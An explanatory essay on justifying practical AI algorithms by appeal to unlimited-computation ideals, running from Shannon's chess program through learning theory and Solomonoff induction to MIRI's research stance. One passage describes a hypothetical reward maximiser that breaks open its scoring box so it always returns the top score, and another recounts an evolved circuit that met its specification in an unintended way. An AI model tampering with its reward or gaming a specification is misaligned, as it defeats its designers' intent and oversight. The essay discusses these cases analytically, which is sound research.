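# What counts as an unbounded justification for a bounded AI algorithm

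## Four ways to justify an algorithm, shown on a chess program

An unbounded justification is an argument for a practical algorithm based on an ideal computation that no real computer could carry out. The argument is that the ideal would give an answer worth having and that the practical algorithm comes close to the ideal. Such arguments are common in artificial intelligence (AI) because the best possible answer to a problem is often easy to define but infeasible to compute. One can also defend an algorithm by explaining how it works, proving something about it, or showing how well it has performed. Computer chess has examples of all four kinds of justification.

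The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the word "bounded" to the economist Herbert Simon, who wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one that has only the information and computing capacity of real organisms. A bounded algorithm likewise runs on a real computer with limited time, memory and data. An unbounded algorithm's steps are specified just as exactly, but running them takes more time, memory or data than anyone could supply.

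### Perfect play and its price

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described both kinds of algorithm for chess. He began with a machine that would never make a mistake. It lists every legal move from the present position, then every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. Every game ends eventually, because the rules make it a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Each line of play finishes in a win, a loss or a draw, and the machine can work backward from these results to label every earlier position as won, lost or drawn.

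Shannon then estimated how long the tree search would take. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10^120 lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move (his own figures give about 10^106). He also described a "dictionary" with the correct move for every possible position. A machine with that dictionary would need almost no time to play, but the dictionary would have about 10^43 entries, too many to store.

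Both players see the whole board, so neither difficulty comes from missing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar case from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory of rational choice, even if the computation cost more than the prize was worth.

Some ideals take little computation. Shannon pointed to an exact test for Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Engineers had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly.

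Edgar Allan Poe had no ideal for chess when he argued in 1836 that Johann Maelzel's touring chess automaton must have a person inside. He wrote, in a passage reproduced on the website History of Information, that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no particular chess move follows from the last, and the opponent's will interrupts any sequence a machine might have. He thought the point could be given "a mathematical demonstration, a priori". A chess master was hiding inside, but Poe's argument fails because a program that searches a tree of moves doesn't need to predict the opponent's move. The tree has a branch for each one.

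In the same essay in the Southern Literary Messenger, Poe also argued that a true machine would always win, because the principle that let it win one game would extend to all games. Shannon called this a non sequitur. Poe's argument is partly right about tree search, since the same procedure does reach perfect play if carried far enough, but he left out how much computation that would take.

### Searching a few moves deep

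Shannon's practical program stops the search after a few moves and scores the positions it has reached. He offered this scoring function as an illustration, with further terms to come:

score = material − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × legal moves

Each term is White's figure minus Black's. Material counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn. These values come from chess lore. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. Weak pawns are those with structural faults, such as two of one colour on the same file. Shannon called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 merely his "rough estimate".

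The ideal, an exact evaluation of a chess position, has only three possible values (won, drawn and lost), while Shannon's function has a more or less continuous range. He thought this was appropriate because every won position is equally good to a perfect player, but a fallible player wins far more easily when a queen ahead than when a pawn ahead.

To choose a move from such scores, the program assumes that each side will pick what is best for itself and works back from the end. This is minimax. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, that Black has three replies to each, and that the nine resulting positions have these scores, where higher is better for White:

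| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Black's best reply gives |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +3, +5 | −7 |
| C | +2, −6, +8 | −6 |

Black moves last and takes the lowest score in each row. White therefore chooses among +1, −7 and −6, and plays A. White cannot get the +8 under C because Black would choose a lower score. Shannon's own diagram has the same shape and the same three minima. A deeper search alternates between taking the lowest and highest scores, level by level. Shannon estimated that searching three moves for each side would mean evaluating about 10^9 positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond per position.

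Much of that work is unnecessary. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the result. The computer scientist John McCarthy, quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha Beta*, remarked that the early chess programmers, including Shannon, had not noticed it. *The Alpha-Beta Heuristic* (Edwards and Hart, 1961) gave one of the early descriptions. As it searches, the program tracks alpha, the best score White can already guarantee, and beta, the lowest score to which Black can already hold White. It abandons a branch as soon as the value there can no longer fall between them.

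In the table, the program reads all three scores in row A and sets alpha to +1. The first score in row B is −7. Black can already hold White to −7 there, so B is worse than A whatever the other two scores are, and the program skips them. In row C, the first score is +2, which is above alpha, so the program reads the next one. That score is −6, so C is also worse than A and the program stops. It has read six of the nine scores and still returns +1. If it had taken the rows in the order B, C, A, it would have read all nine and returned the same value.

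The saving therefore depends on trying good moves early. For a tree with W moves at every position and a depth of D single moves, Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the best case, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore had proved:

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1 final positions,

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. With 35 moves per position, about the chess average, and a depth of 4, full minimax scores 35^4 = 1,500,625 final positions. Alpha-beta at its best scores 1,225 + 1,225 − 1 = 2,449. In the worst order it saves nothing. Good programs came much nearer to the best case than to the worst: Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured three tournament programs, for checkers, Othello and chess, and found that where a cut-off occurred well above the bottom of the tree, the first move tried had produced it more than 90 per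 cent of the time.

### What the proof covers

Escardó and Oliva (2026) proved in *Alpha-Beta Pruning via Monadic Continuations* that pruning never changes the answer in their version of the algorithm, and they checked the proof in Agda, a program that verifies each logical step. If the true minimax value lies strictly between alpha and beta, the pruned search returns exactly that value. If the true value is at or below alpha, so is the returned value, and if the true value is at or above beta, so is the returned value. The proof is by induction, from finished games back to the opening position.

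If every possible result of the game lies strictly between the starting bounds, the first part of the theorem guarantees before the search begins that the answer will be exact. Escardó and Oliva started their tic-tac-toe search with −1 and +1, which are themselves possible results, so they could not rely on that guarantee. The search returned 0, a draw, which had to be exact because it lies strictly between the bounds. It looked at 9,335 complete plays instead of 362,880.

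Tournament programs add refinements, and each one needs its own argument. A common refinement is a table of stored results, which is useful because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. In *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025) examined two closely related depth-limited programs with such tables. Since a stored result may come from a deeper search than the current one, they counted a returned value as correct if it fits some tree that is complete to the requested depth and perhaps extends further in places. They gave a machine-checked proof that one program meets this criterion and a counterexample for the other, which was adapted from Marsland's review. In the counterexample, the tree at the requested depth has the value 1 and the only permitted deeper tree has the value 4, but the program returns 2 because a stored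 bound leads it to skip the branch worth 1. They leave open whether the fault lies in the program or in their criterion.

### Four kinds of support, and how they come apart

A chess program can have four kinds of support. An ideal specification is an exact statement of what to compute, however much computation that takes. For chess, it is perfect play. A mechanism-level account describes the steps and representations that produce a move, including how the program lists moves, how deep it searches, and what it counts when it scores a position. A proof of correctness shows that a particular program meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. For example, the alpha-beta theorem shows that alpha-beta search returns the minimax value at the searched depth. The playing record is the program's results against opponents.

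The perfect Nim player has all four justifications. Whole-tree search in chess has an ideal behind it but will never have a record, because nobody can run it. Shannon described a program that picks a legal move at random. Anyone can understand its mechanism completely, but when Shannon played a few games against it, he usually checkmated it in four or five moves.

A program can also satisfy the proof and still play badly. If we reverse the sign of every weight in Shannon's scoring function, losing its queen raises the program's score, but the alpha-beta theorem still holds, and pruning returns the exact minimax value of these absurd scores. Sensible scores don't guarantee good play either, because the proof covers only the searched depth. Marsland describes the "horizon effect", in which a program makes delaying moves that push an inevitable loss just past the point where its search ends.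 In his example, even a search eight single moves deep might credit the program with saving its queen by giving up four pawns, when the queen is lost anyway.

The hand-made scoring function, by contrast, has a record but no proof. Shannon said that the maxims behind it were generalisations from many games, with "a kind of statistical validity", and that every one probably had counterexamples. A whole program can also have a good record without a proof, and even with errors in its code. *Computer Chess and Search* reports that Deep Thought, from Carnegie Mellon University, convincingly won the 1989 world computer championship despite several programming errors. Its results were good evidence that it could beat the other entrants, but no evidence that its code did what its programmers intended.

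### When the program learns its own weights

Shannon thought the main weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested a higher-level program that would change the weights based on game results, though he doubted that the methods he had thought of were practical. Machine learning now does this routinely and has its own vocabulary.

A loss function turns each error into a number. Suppose the scoring function outputs a probability that White will win, and the loss is the squared difference between that probability and the result, counted as 1 for a White win and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 0.8 then gives a loss of 0.04 if White wins and 0.64 if not. Training repeatedly adjusts a function's weights to lower its average loss on a set of examples. A neural network is a function with many weights, arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs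 by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Shannon could say what each of his weights stood for, but a large network may have billions of weights, whose values are set by training rather than by a person.

Here data become the scarce resource. Suppose White wins 70 per cent of the games that reach a certain position. A forecast of 0.7 has the lowest average loss, 0.21 per game, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. The ideal function would give the right frequency for every position. We can define it in one sentence, but estimating each frequency directly would take an unlimited supply of games, since any real collection leaves most positions unseen.

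A conclusion drawn from limited data also depends on a prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence. Someone might think it equally likely that the side with an extra pawn wins 60 per cent of games or 80 per cent. After one win, the probability of the 80 per cent hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. This calculation is easy with two hypotheses, but an ideal reasoner that applied the same rule to every hypothesis it could state might need unlimited computing time, even though it would need no more data than it already had.

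## What an unbounded justification has to contain

Perfect play is an ideal for Shannon's chess program, but citing an ideal doesn't justify a program. Someone could cite the same ideal for his random-move player, since it picks legal moves and the best move is always a legal one. To justify a practical algorithm, an argument from an ideal needs three things: an ideal that someone could write as a program for an unlimited computer, a reason to want that program's output, and an approximation argument, which shows that the practical algorithm comes close to the ideal in the respects that matter. This three-part test is a synthesis of what such arguments depend on in chess, statistics and the theory of prediction, not a standard definition.

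### An ideal that someone could program

Shannon's perfect player meets the first requirement. No computer could finish running its program, but a reader can check that no step is missing.

Shannon's paper defines what makes a chess move good. The rules settle the value of a finished game, and an earlier position is worth the best result that the player to move can force from it. Suppose a definition said instead that the ideal program plays the move m with the greatest "ideal goodness", G(m). The formula looks as exact as anything in Shannon's paper, but it leaves G undefined. A programmer could write the code that draws the board and takes in the opponent's moves, with random numbers standing in for G, but wouldn't know what to write to calculate G itself. A faster computer would not help, because nobody has decided what makes a move good under this definition.

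Sometimes most of the program exists and the gap sits in a single term. Take a robot that chooses its actions by the reward it expects. Given unlimited computing, researchers know how to specify such a robot as long as its computer stands outside the world it acts on and exchanges only sensor readings and motor commands with it. A real robot could drop an anvil on its own computer. A tempting repair is to write

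value of an action = expected reward + R,

where R is the value of every effect that the action has on the robot's own hardware. There is a program for the first term and none for R, which now holds the whole difficulty. The formula still looks complete, so a reader can easily miss this.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tests for such gaps by asking whether anyone could write the program for a computer the size of Jupiter. The program is required because without it there is no definite output to want or approximate. The imaginary computer may have unlimited data as well as unlimited time, as long as the definition makes clear what the data are. The program may also run forever, getting closer to its answer the longer it runs, as some ideals require.

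### A reason to want its output

An exact ideal can still be worthless. For example, reversing every sign in Shannon's scoring function defines an exact minimax value that no chess player would want.

MIRI gives a less obvious case, a box that shows a picture, asks questions about it and scores the answers. A brute-force program could treat every Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer running one program) up to some size as a hypothesis about the box. It would discard the hypotheses that contradict what it has observed, weight the rest by simplicity, and take the actions with the highest predicted score. This program becomes very good at answering questions if the box is indestructible, but if the box can break, the highest-scoring plan is probably to open it and alter it so that it always gives the top score. The program is specified just as exactly in both cases, but with a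 breakable box, a high score is no longer a reason to want what the program does.

### An argument that the algorithm comes close

For a chess program, this argument has two steps. The first is the alpha-beta theorem, which shows that the pruned search gives the same value as a full search of the same depth. The second step, from that full search to perfect play, has no theorem to support it and relies on the scoring function and the program's results.

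The argument also needs a definition of "close". A program that matches perfect play on 99 moves in 100 but gives away its queen on the other will lose most of its games against strong opponents. The share of matching moves is therefore the wrong measure of closeness if the goal is to win, even though it is easy to calculate.

### The ideal behind supervised learning

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labeled with the right answers. The loss can be squared error, but classifiers more often train on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the function gave to the label that occurred. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats. If White wins, a forecast of 0.9 for a White win has a loss of 0.105 nats, and a forecast of 0.1 has a loss of 2.303 nats.

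Let q be the true probability that White wins from some position, and p the forecast. The expected loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of the expected loss is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is negative when p is below q, zero when p equals q and positive when p is above q. Forecasting the true probability therefore minimises the expected loss. If q is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.611 nats for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.765 nats for a forecast of 0.9. A forecast of 1 has an infinite expected loss, because White fails to win 30 per cent of the time and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

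The gap of 0.154 nats between the first two forecasts is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a forecast is from the true probabilities. With any number of labels it is

Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

It cannot be negative. Since ln t is at most t − 1, the sum of qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) is at most the sum of pᵢ − qᵢ, which is zero because each set of probabilities adds up to one. So no forecast does better than the true probabilities, however many labels there are.

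A function that can make a separate forecast for every input does best overall by giving each input its true probability. The function that does this is the ideal minimiser, and it is worth wanting because someone who knows the true probability of each label can work out the best decision for any weighting of the possible mistakes. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best choice is the most probable label. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call a classifier that always chooses this label the Bayes optimal classifier. This reason for wanting the ideal minimiser holds only if the labels record what the user cares about. If all the training games were between beginners, the ideal minimiser would give the exact chances of beginners.

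A function can be close to optimal in average loss and still be far off in a case that matters. Suppose it correctly forecasts 0.7 for 999 of 1,000 positions but forecasts 0.999 for the last, where the true probability is also 0.7. Its average gap in loss is only about 0.0015 nats, but someone who stakes everything on the last position is relying on a badly wrong forecast.

An unlimited computer alone is not enough to write the ideal minimiser as a program because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a learner doesn't know the true distribution and so cannot calculate the true error of any function. With unlimited data, the program is easy to write. It waits until an input has occurred many times and counts the labels. Estimating a probability of 0.7 to within about 0.01 takes some 2,100 games from the same position. For pictures, the method is hopeless in practice, because a colour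 image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take about 10^7398 forms. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of such images, has 60,000.

### Unlimited computing with limited data

A developer with unlimited computing but limited data can't measure the expected loss, so they will minimise the training loss, which is the average loss over the examples at hand. Suppose each input appears once. The loss on an example is −ln p, where p is the probability given to its label, and this is zero only when p is 1. The exact minimiser therefore memorises the training set, giving every label in it probability 1. If a position had appeared ten times with seven White wins, the minimiser would forecast 0.7, but if it appeared in only one game, the forecast would be 1 or 0. The training loss doesn't constrain forecasts for inputs outside the training set, so countless functions reach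 zero loss on the examples and disagree everywhere else.

A small example shows the damage. Take a set of positions from each of which White wins 70 per cent of games, and give the learner one game from each. Limit its forecasts to the range from 0.01 to 0.99, to keep the losses finite. The exact minimiser forecasts 0.99 where White won and 0.01 where White did not, for a training loss of 0.01 nats. Then play one new game from each position. The new result matches the old one with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so the expected loss is

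0.58 × 0.010 + 0.42 × 4.605 = 1.94 nats.

Forecasting 0.7 everywhere would give a log loss of 0.611, and even forecasting 0.5 everywhere would give 0.693. With unlimited computing, the method here produces something worse than a coin-toss forecast, whereas Shannon's chess method produces perfect play.

Splitting the excess loss, meaning the loss above that of the ideal minimiser, into three parts shows where the trouble lies. Sterkenburg and colleagues define an approximation error, which comes from the limits of what the model can represent, and an estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample. They treat optimisation, or finding a good function, as a separate problem. If training in the chess example stops early, at a forecast of 0.8 everywhere, the loss is 0.639 nats.

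| Part of the excess loss | Comparison | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | Best function the model can represent, against the ideal minimiser | 0.611 − 0.611 = 0 |
| Estimation | Exact minimiser of the training loss, against the best function the model can represent | 1.940 − 0.611 = 1.329 |
| Optimisation | Function that training returned, against the exact minimiser of the training loss | 0.639 − 1.940 = −1.301 |

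The total is 0.028 nats. The optimisation part is negative because the unfinished training gave a much better function than reaching the minimum would have. Someone who defends a network by saying that its training came close to the minimum is talking about this part, and a small value for it is not evidence that the total is small.

Classical learning theory does have a theorem that provides an approximation argument for the estimation part. The theorem relies on the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, then a large enough sample ensures, with high probability, that the training error of every function in the class is within some margin ε of its true error. The practical procedure of choosing the function with the lowest training error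 then gives a true error at most 2ε above the best in the class, because training error can be up to ε too low for the chosen function and up to ε too high for the best one. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the theory contributes much less to the approximation part, which depends on whether someone chose a suitable class for the problem.

### The random-label experiment and a reply

The theorem gives little help with large neural networks, as a well-known experiment showed. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with labels assigned at random from the ten classes. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights and none of the usual measures against overfitting, classified 100 per cent of the training images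 correctly in both runs. On new images it scored 85.75 per cent after training on the true labels and 9.78 per cent after training on the random ones, about the same as guessing.

Training remained easy with the random labels. Zhang and colleagues left the training settings unchanged, and the networks took only a small constant factor longer to train. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a network fitted 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, a small fraction of the number in the Inception network.

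For random labels, the ideal minimiser gives every class a probability of 0.1, for a loss of ln 10, or 2.303 nats. The trained networks ended far from it. Yet everything a developer might say about the loss, the network and the training procedure was equally true of both runs, which differed only in their data. So the claim that a network minimises its loss cannot by itself establish that the network is close to the ideal.

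The experiment also shows that the classical theorem gives no useful guarantee for these networks. The theorem's margin between training error and true error has to hold for every possible distribution of labels, including random ones, and with random labels the gap was about 90 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also tried the standard methods for discouraging complicated solutions. These raised the score on new images to about 89 per cent, but the network did well without them, so they could not be the main reason for its success.

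Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replied that the explanation did not need a new theory. He pointed to a bound that depends on the particular function that training returns and ignores how many other functions the network could have represented. Before seeing the data, assign every possible function h a prior weight P(h), with weights that sum to at most one. For an error rate between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

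true error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n].

The proof starts with a standard inequality for one fixed function, whose true error exceeds its training error by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). If we choose ε for each function h so that this bound equals δP(h), then the probability that any function's true error exceeds its training error by more than its ε is at most δ.

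If the prior favours functions that fit in a small computer file, the bound can be calculated. With 50,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, a function that compresses to 1,000 bits has a true error at most about 8 percentage points above its training error. Storing 1.6 million weights at 32 bits each, without compression, makes the second term about 19, which is useless because error can't exceed 1. A function that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits even with the best compression, which makes the term about 1.07, also useless. The bound therefore distinguishes the two runs of the experiment, which the classical bound could not do. Wilson reports that he and five colleagues used this approach in 2022 to prove, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of no more than 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. Since the ideal's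 own error can't be below zero, that network's error is also at most 16.6 points above the ideal's.

Wilson goes further and says that large networks have a built-in preference for simple functions, which tend to work well on real data. He shows that a polynomial with 150 powers of x, trained with a larger penalty on higher powers, behaves similarly: it can fit pure noise but still finds simple patterns when they are there. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the bound is tight only if functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which depends on the data. They add that simplicity depends on the language of description, since a function with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. They also know of no theorem that connects an individual function's simplicity to success on new data, as the classical theorem does for the capacity of a class.

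The objection is right about the explanation, but it doesn't affect the bound. Once someone has trained a network, compressed it and measured the file, the bound on its error holds whether or not anyone can explain why the file was small. This is an approximation argument for one network on data like its training data. But it came from measuring the network, and nobody could have derived it from the loss function.

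### An ideal that needs only finite data

Wilson mentions Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, as an ideal learning system. It predicts the next bit of a sequence of zeros and ones. Its requirements are the opposite of the ideal minimiser's, because it needs unlimited computing but only the data seen so far.

Every hypothesis is a computer program that gives a probability for each next bit. A hypothesis whose shortest program is k bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−k), so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. After each bit, the method multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit and rescales the results. If the longer program gives ten bits in a row twice the probability that the shorter one does, their weights become equal. The prediction is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts.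 Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the preference for simplicity with a run of zeros. A program that prints zeros forever takes two lines of Python, and one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones takes several more.

The case for wanting these predictions is a theorem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof of its main step. Suppose the true source of the data, μ, is one of the hypotheses, with a program of k bits. The weighted average gives any sequence x a probability ξ(x) that includes the contribution of μ, so

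ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−k) μ(x), and therefore −ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + k ln 2.

A predictor's losses on the bits of a sequence add up to the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the whole sequence. So Solomonoff's predictor loses at most k ln 2 nats more than a predictor that uses the true probabilities, however long the sequence is.

Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, carry the argument on to the probabilities themselves. Averaged over the sequences that μ might produce, the extra loss is a sum of Kullback-Leibler divergences, one for each step. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits the distance between the forecasts. For forecasts of a single bit, the squared difference is at most half the divergence. (With 0.7 and 0.9, the squared difference is 0.04 and half the divergence is 0.077.) Adding up all the steps gives

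expected total of (forecast − true probability)² ≤ (k ln 2)/2.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 347. On average, the forecasts can then be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 steps, even if the sequence never ends. Solomonoff first proved a limit of this kind 14 years after he proposed his method. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes it as the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity.

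The theorem assumes that some program computes the true probabilities, but it doesn't require independent examples from a fixed distribution, as the classical theorem does. Sterkenburg calls the computability assumption a real restriction that is hard to evaluate, because it amounts to a claim that nature is computable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, studied sequences in which a computable rule fixes only some of the bits, such as those where every second bit repeats the one before it. The total squared error on the fixed bits is still finite, but their limit on it grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program, while Solomonoff's grows in proportion to k. For bits that follow from a computable classification rule, they proved a limit that is only polynomial in the program's length, provided the program runs within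 a fixed time bound.

The theorem limits only the total error, and *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that nothing useful follows about the prediction at any particular step. The value of k also depends on the programming language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that changing the universal machine, in effect changing the language, alters the limit only by a constant. That constant can be large. Neth describes languages in which the switch from zeros to ones is the simple pattern, so a predictor built on them predicts a one after a long run of zeros.

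Solomonoff induction passes the first part of the test only in the weaker sense, because no program can finish calculating its predictions. An unlimited computer can run all the programs side by side, a little longer each time, and add up the weights of those that have reproduced the data. The totals approach the right values, but nobody can tell how near they are. Sterkenburg gives a proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that any other predictor that learns every computable sequence must also be uncomputable. If a computer can run a predictor to completion, then a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor loses at least 0.693 nats on every bit of that sequence, so it never learns it.

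The third part, the approximation argument, is mostly missing here too. Neth points out that computable approximations to Solomonoff's predictor don't always converge with one another, so two engineers using different approximations could go on disagreeing however much data they shared. Goldberg and colleagues present a theorem that an efficient version exists if a fast algorithm can estimate how far a string compresses into a short program that also runs quickly. The efficient version needs much more data. If the source has a 1,000-bit program and forecasts must be within 0.1 on nine steps in ten, the unlimited method needs about a million bits and the efficient one about 10^14, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also say that learning problems this general are intractable if standard conjectures in cryptography are true. On that view, a practical approximation has to give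 up some of the generality that made the ideal attractive.

A developer who says that a network "minimises a loss" offers a weaker justification than this. If the loss is cross-entropy, the developer has specified a definite and usually worthwhile ideal, the true probability of each label given the input, but has not shown that the network approximates it. Networks that memorised random labels fit the same description equally well. The missing argument requires either a limit on the particular network's error, such as the one Wilson describes, or evidence about what trained networks compute.

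## The view that an ideal solution must come first

A developer who trains a classifier on cross-entropy can say what the ideal classifier would do, but for some other problems in AI, nobody can describe the ideal solution. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argue that researchers should work on those problems before anyone builds highly capable systems, and that the first step is to find a solution that would work on a computer with unlimited processing power.

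Yudkowsky argues that a problem no program can solve with unlimited computing has no practical solution either, because any program that runs on a small computer also runs on a larger one. He also argues that someone who can't describe even a hugely wasteful program for a task doesn't yet understand what work the program has to do. Poe was in this position with chess because he hadn't thought of the tree of moves. Yudkowsky adds that this kind of confusion doesn't prove that working on the unlimited case is the best way to resolve it.

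The argument about computers does not fully carry over to people, because developers can sometimes produce a solution they cannot describe. A search or a training procedure may find a program that they could never have written. Soares accepts this, and has said he would be less worried if people had to understand good reasoning before they could build a system that reasons well. His claim is about reliability. In a 2015 essay for MIRI, he wrote that trial and error had produced many useful applications but would not be enough for a system more intelligent than people, because its designers would need great confidence in its safety before testing it online.

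The essay divides open problems in AI into those people know how to solve by brute force and those they don't. Soares put computer vision and language processing among the brute-force problems, along with any task in which a machine learns to earn a reward. He expected ordinary AI research to find practical methods for these, since such methods make systems more capable. MIRI chose to work on problems that nobody could solve even by brute force.

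### A machine that makes diamonds

Soares's example of such a problem is building a machine whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The machine has a computer the size of Jupiter, an internet connection, and robotic factories and laboratories. Diamond means carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example removes two familiar difficulties, the shortage of computing power and the vagueness of human values, so any remaining difficulty must have another cause.

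The machine has to model the world, predict what would happen under each plan, and rank the outcomes. If the goal were a score that arrived through a sensor, the brute-force program that answers questions about pictures could do all of this. With a weight wₕ for each hypothesis h that fits the observations, it would choose the plan with the highest value of

Σ wₕ × scoreₕ(plan).

Suppose two hypotheses are left, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If they predict scores of 10 and 2 for plan A, and 5 and 9 for plan B, then the weighted average is 6.8 for A and 6.6 for B, so the machine chooses A. It doesn't need to examine how either hypothesis works, because each one outputs its predicted score.

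For diamonds, the formula becomes

Σ wₕ × D(stateₕ(plan)),

where stateₕ is what hypothesis h has in memory after simulating the plan, and D counts the diamond in it. Nobody knows how to write D. One hypothesis might store a list of atoms and bonds, and a programmer could write a loop that counts the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Another might make the same predictions using quantum fields, with no list of atoms anywhere, and the loop would find nothing to count. If the machine started with the atomic hypothesis and switched to the quantum one after a new observation, it would lose track of its goal.

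A supervisor could press a button whenever the machine made diamond, which would turn D back into a score. Soares thinks this is much easier but doesn't solve the problem, because correct behaviour in a highly intelligent system won't always mean maximising a signal that a less intelligent person controls.

When the AI researcher Jacob Cannell suggested that unlimited computing might make such problems harder, Soares replied that a programmer can always leave spare computing power unused. Another commenter answered that assuming unlimited computing could still direct attention to the wrong problem. An unlimited machine can replace its whole picture of the world with the most detailed one available, in which carbon atoms may no longer appear. A real machine could not do this, so it would keep a rough model with carbon atoms and a finer one with particles, and use whichever suited the task.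 Its designers would need to match "carbon" in the rough model to the right arrangement of particles in the finer one, which is still a hard problem but a different one from the problem the unlimited machine poses. The commenter expected machine-learning researchers to solve it by experiment, since any generally capable system would need a solution.

### The circuit that worked as a radio

Soares also used an experiment, reported by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, in which an evolutionary search designed oscillators, circuits that produce a regularly repeating signal. The tracks of one resulting circuit worked as a radio receiver, and the circuit amplified an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. It didn't use the board's capacitors, which human designers rely on for oscillators. It would have failed on another board with no computer nearby. Soares pointed out that extensive testing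 on a simulated board would not have revealed this if its programmers hadn't thought to include radio signals.

The circuit satisfied its specification, which was to oscillate on that board, and a search with unlimited computing power might have chosen the same design. Bird and Layzell could have caught the problem with a stricter specification, an inspection of how the circuit worked, or a test in another room. The experiment supports Soares's claim that a search can succeed in ways nobody expected, but it is weaker evidence that people need an ideal solution first.

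### What the view does not require

Soares thinks in-principle solutions are useful mainly for the concepts they supply, and he doesn't propose running the ideal algorithm. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion 46 years after Shannon's paper on chess, didn't search the whole tree of moves, but its designers used the idea of a tree and of working backward from its ends. Soares also doesn't expect exact answers, and told Cannell that he would gladly accept a solution to the diamond problem that relied heavily on statistical modelling.

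Probability theory is his main example of a useful foundation. It can show, for instance, what a system cannot learn. Suppose someone believes that the side with an extra pawn wins either 60 or 80 per cent of games and gives every other figure a probability of zero. If the true figure is 50 per cent, they will never learn it, however many games they see, because zero times anything is zero. They will instead become more and more certain of 60 per cent. A designer who knows this can check the prior for zeros before collecting any data.

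In 2017 Soares wrote that he expected any large software product to have plenty of trivial flaws, and that the code for an advanced AI need not be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe" to be worth running. He was more concerned about early design decisions that look minor, such as one made by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s. They chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and decades later this was still a major source of security holes. He also thought that a serious flaw in an AI design would most often mean that the system didn't work, or that it misbehaved so obviously that its developers would not release it.

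### Reasoning inside the learned parts

An ideal can describe the algorithm people wrote but leave out most of the reasoning the finished system does. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, used the term top-level reasoning for the reasoning a system does through algorithms its designers understand. Subsystem reasoning happens inside the parts those algorithms produce, and the designers don't normally understand what algorithm it follows.

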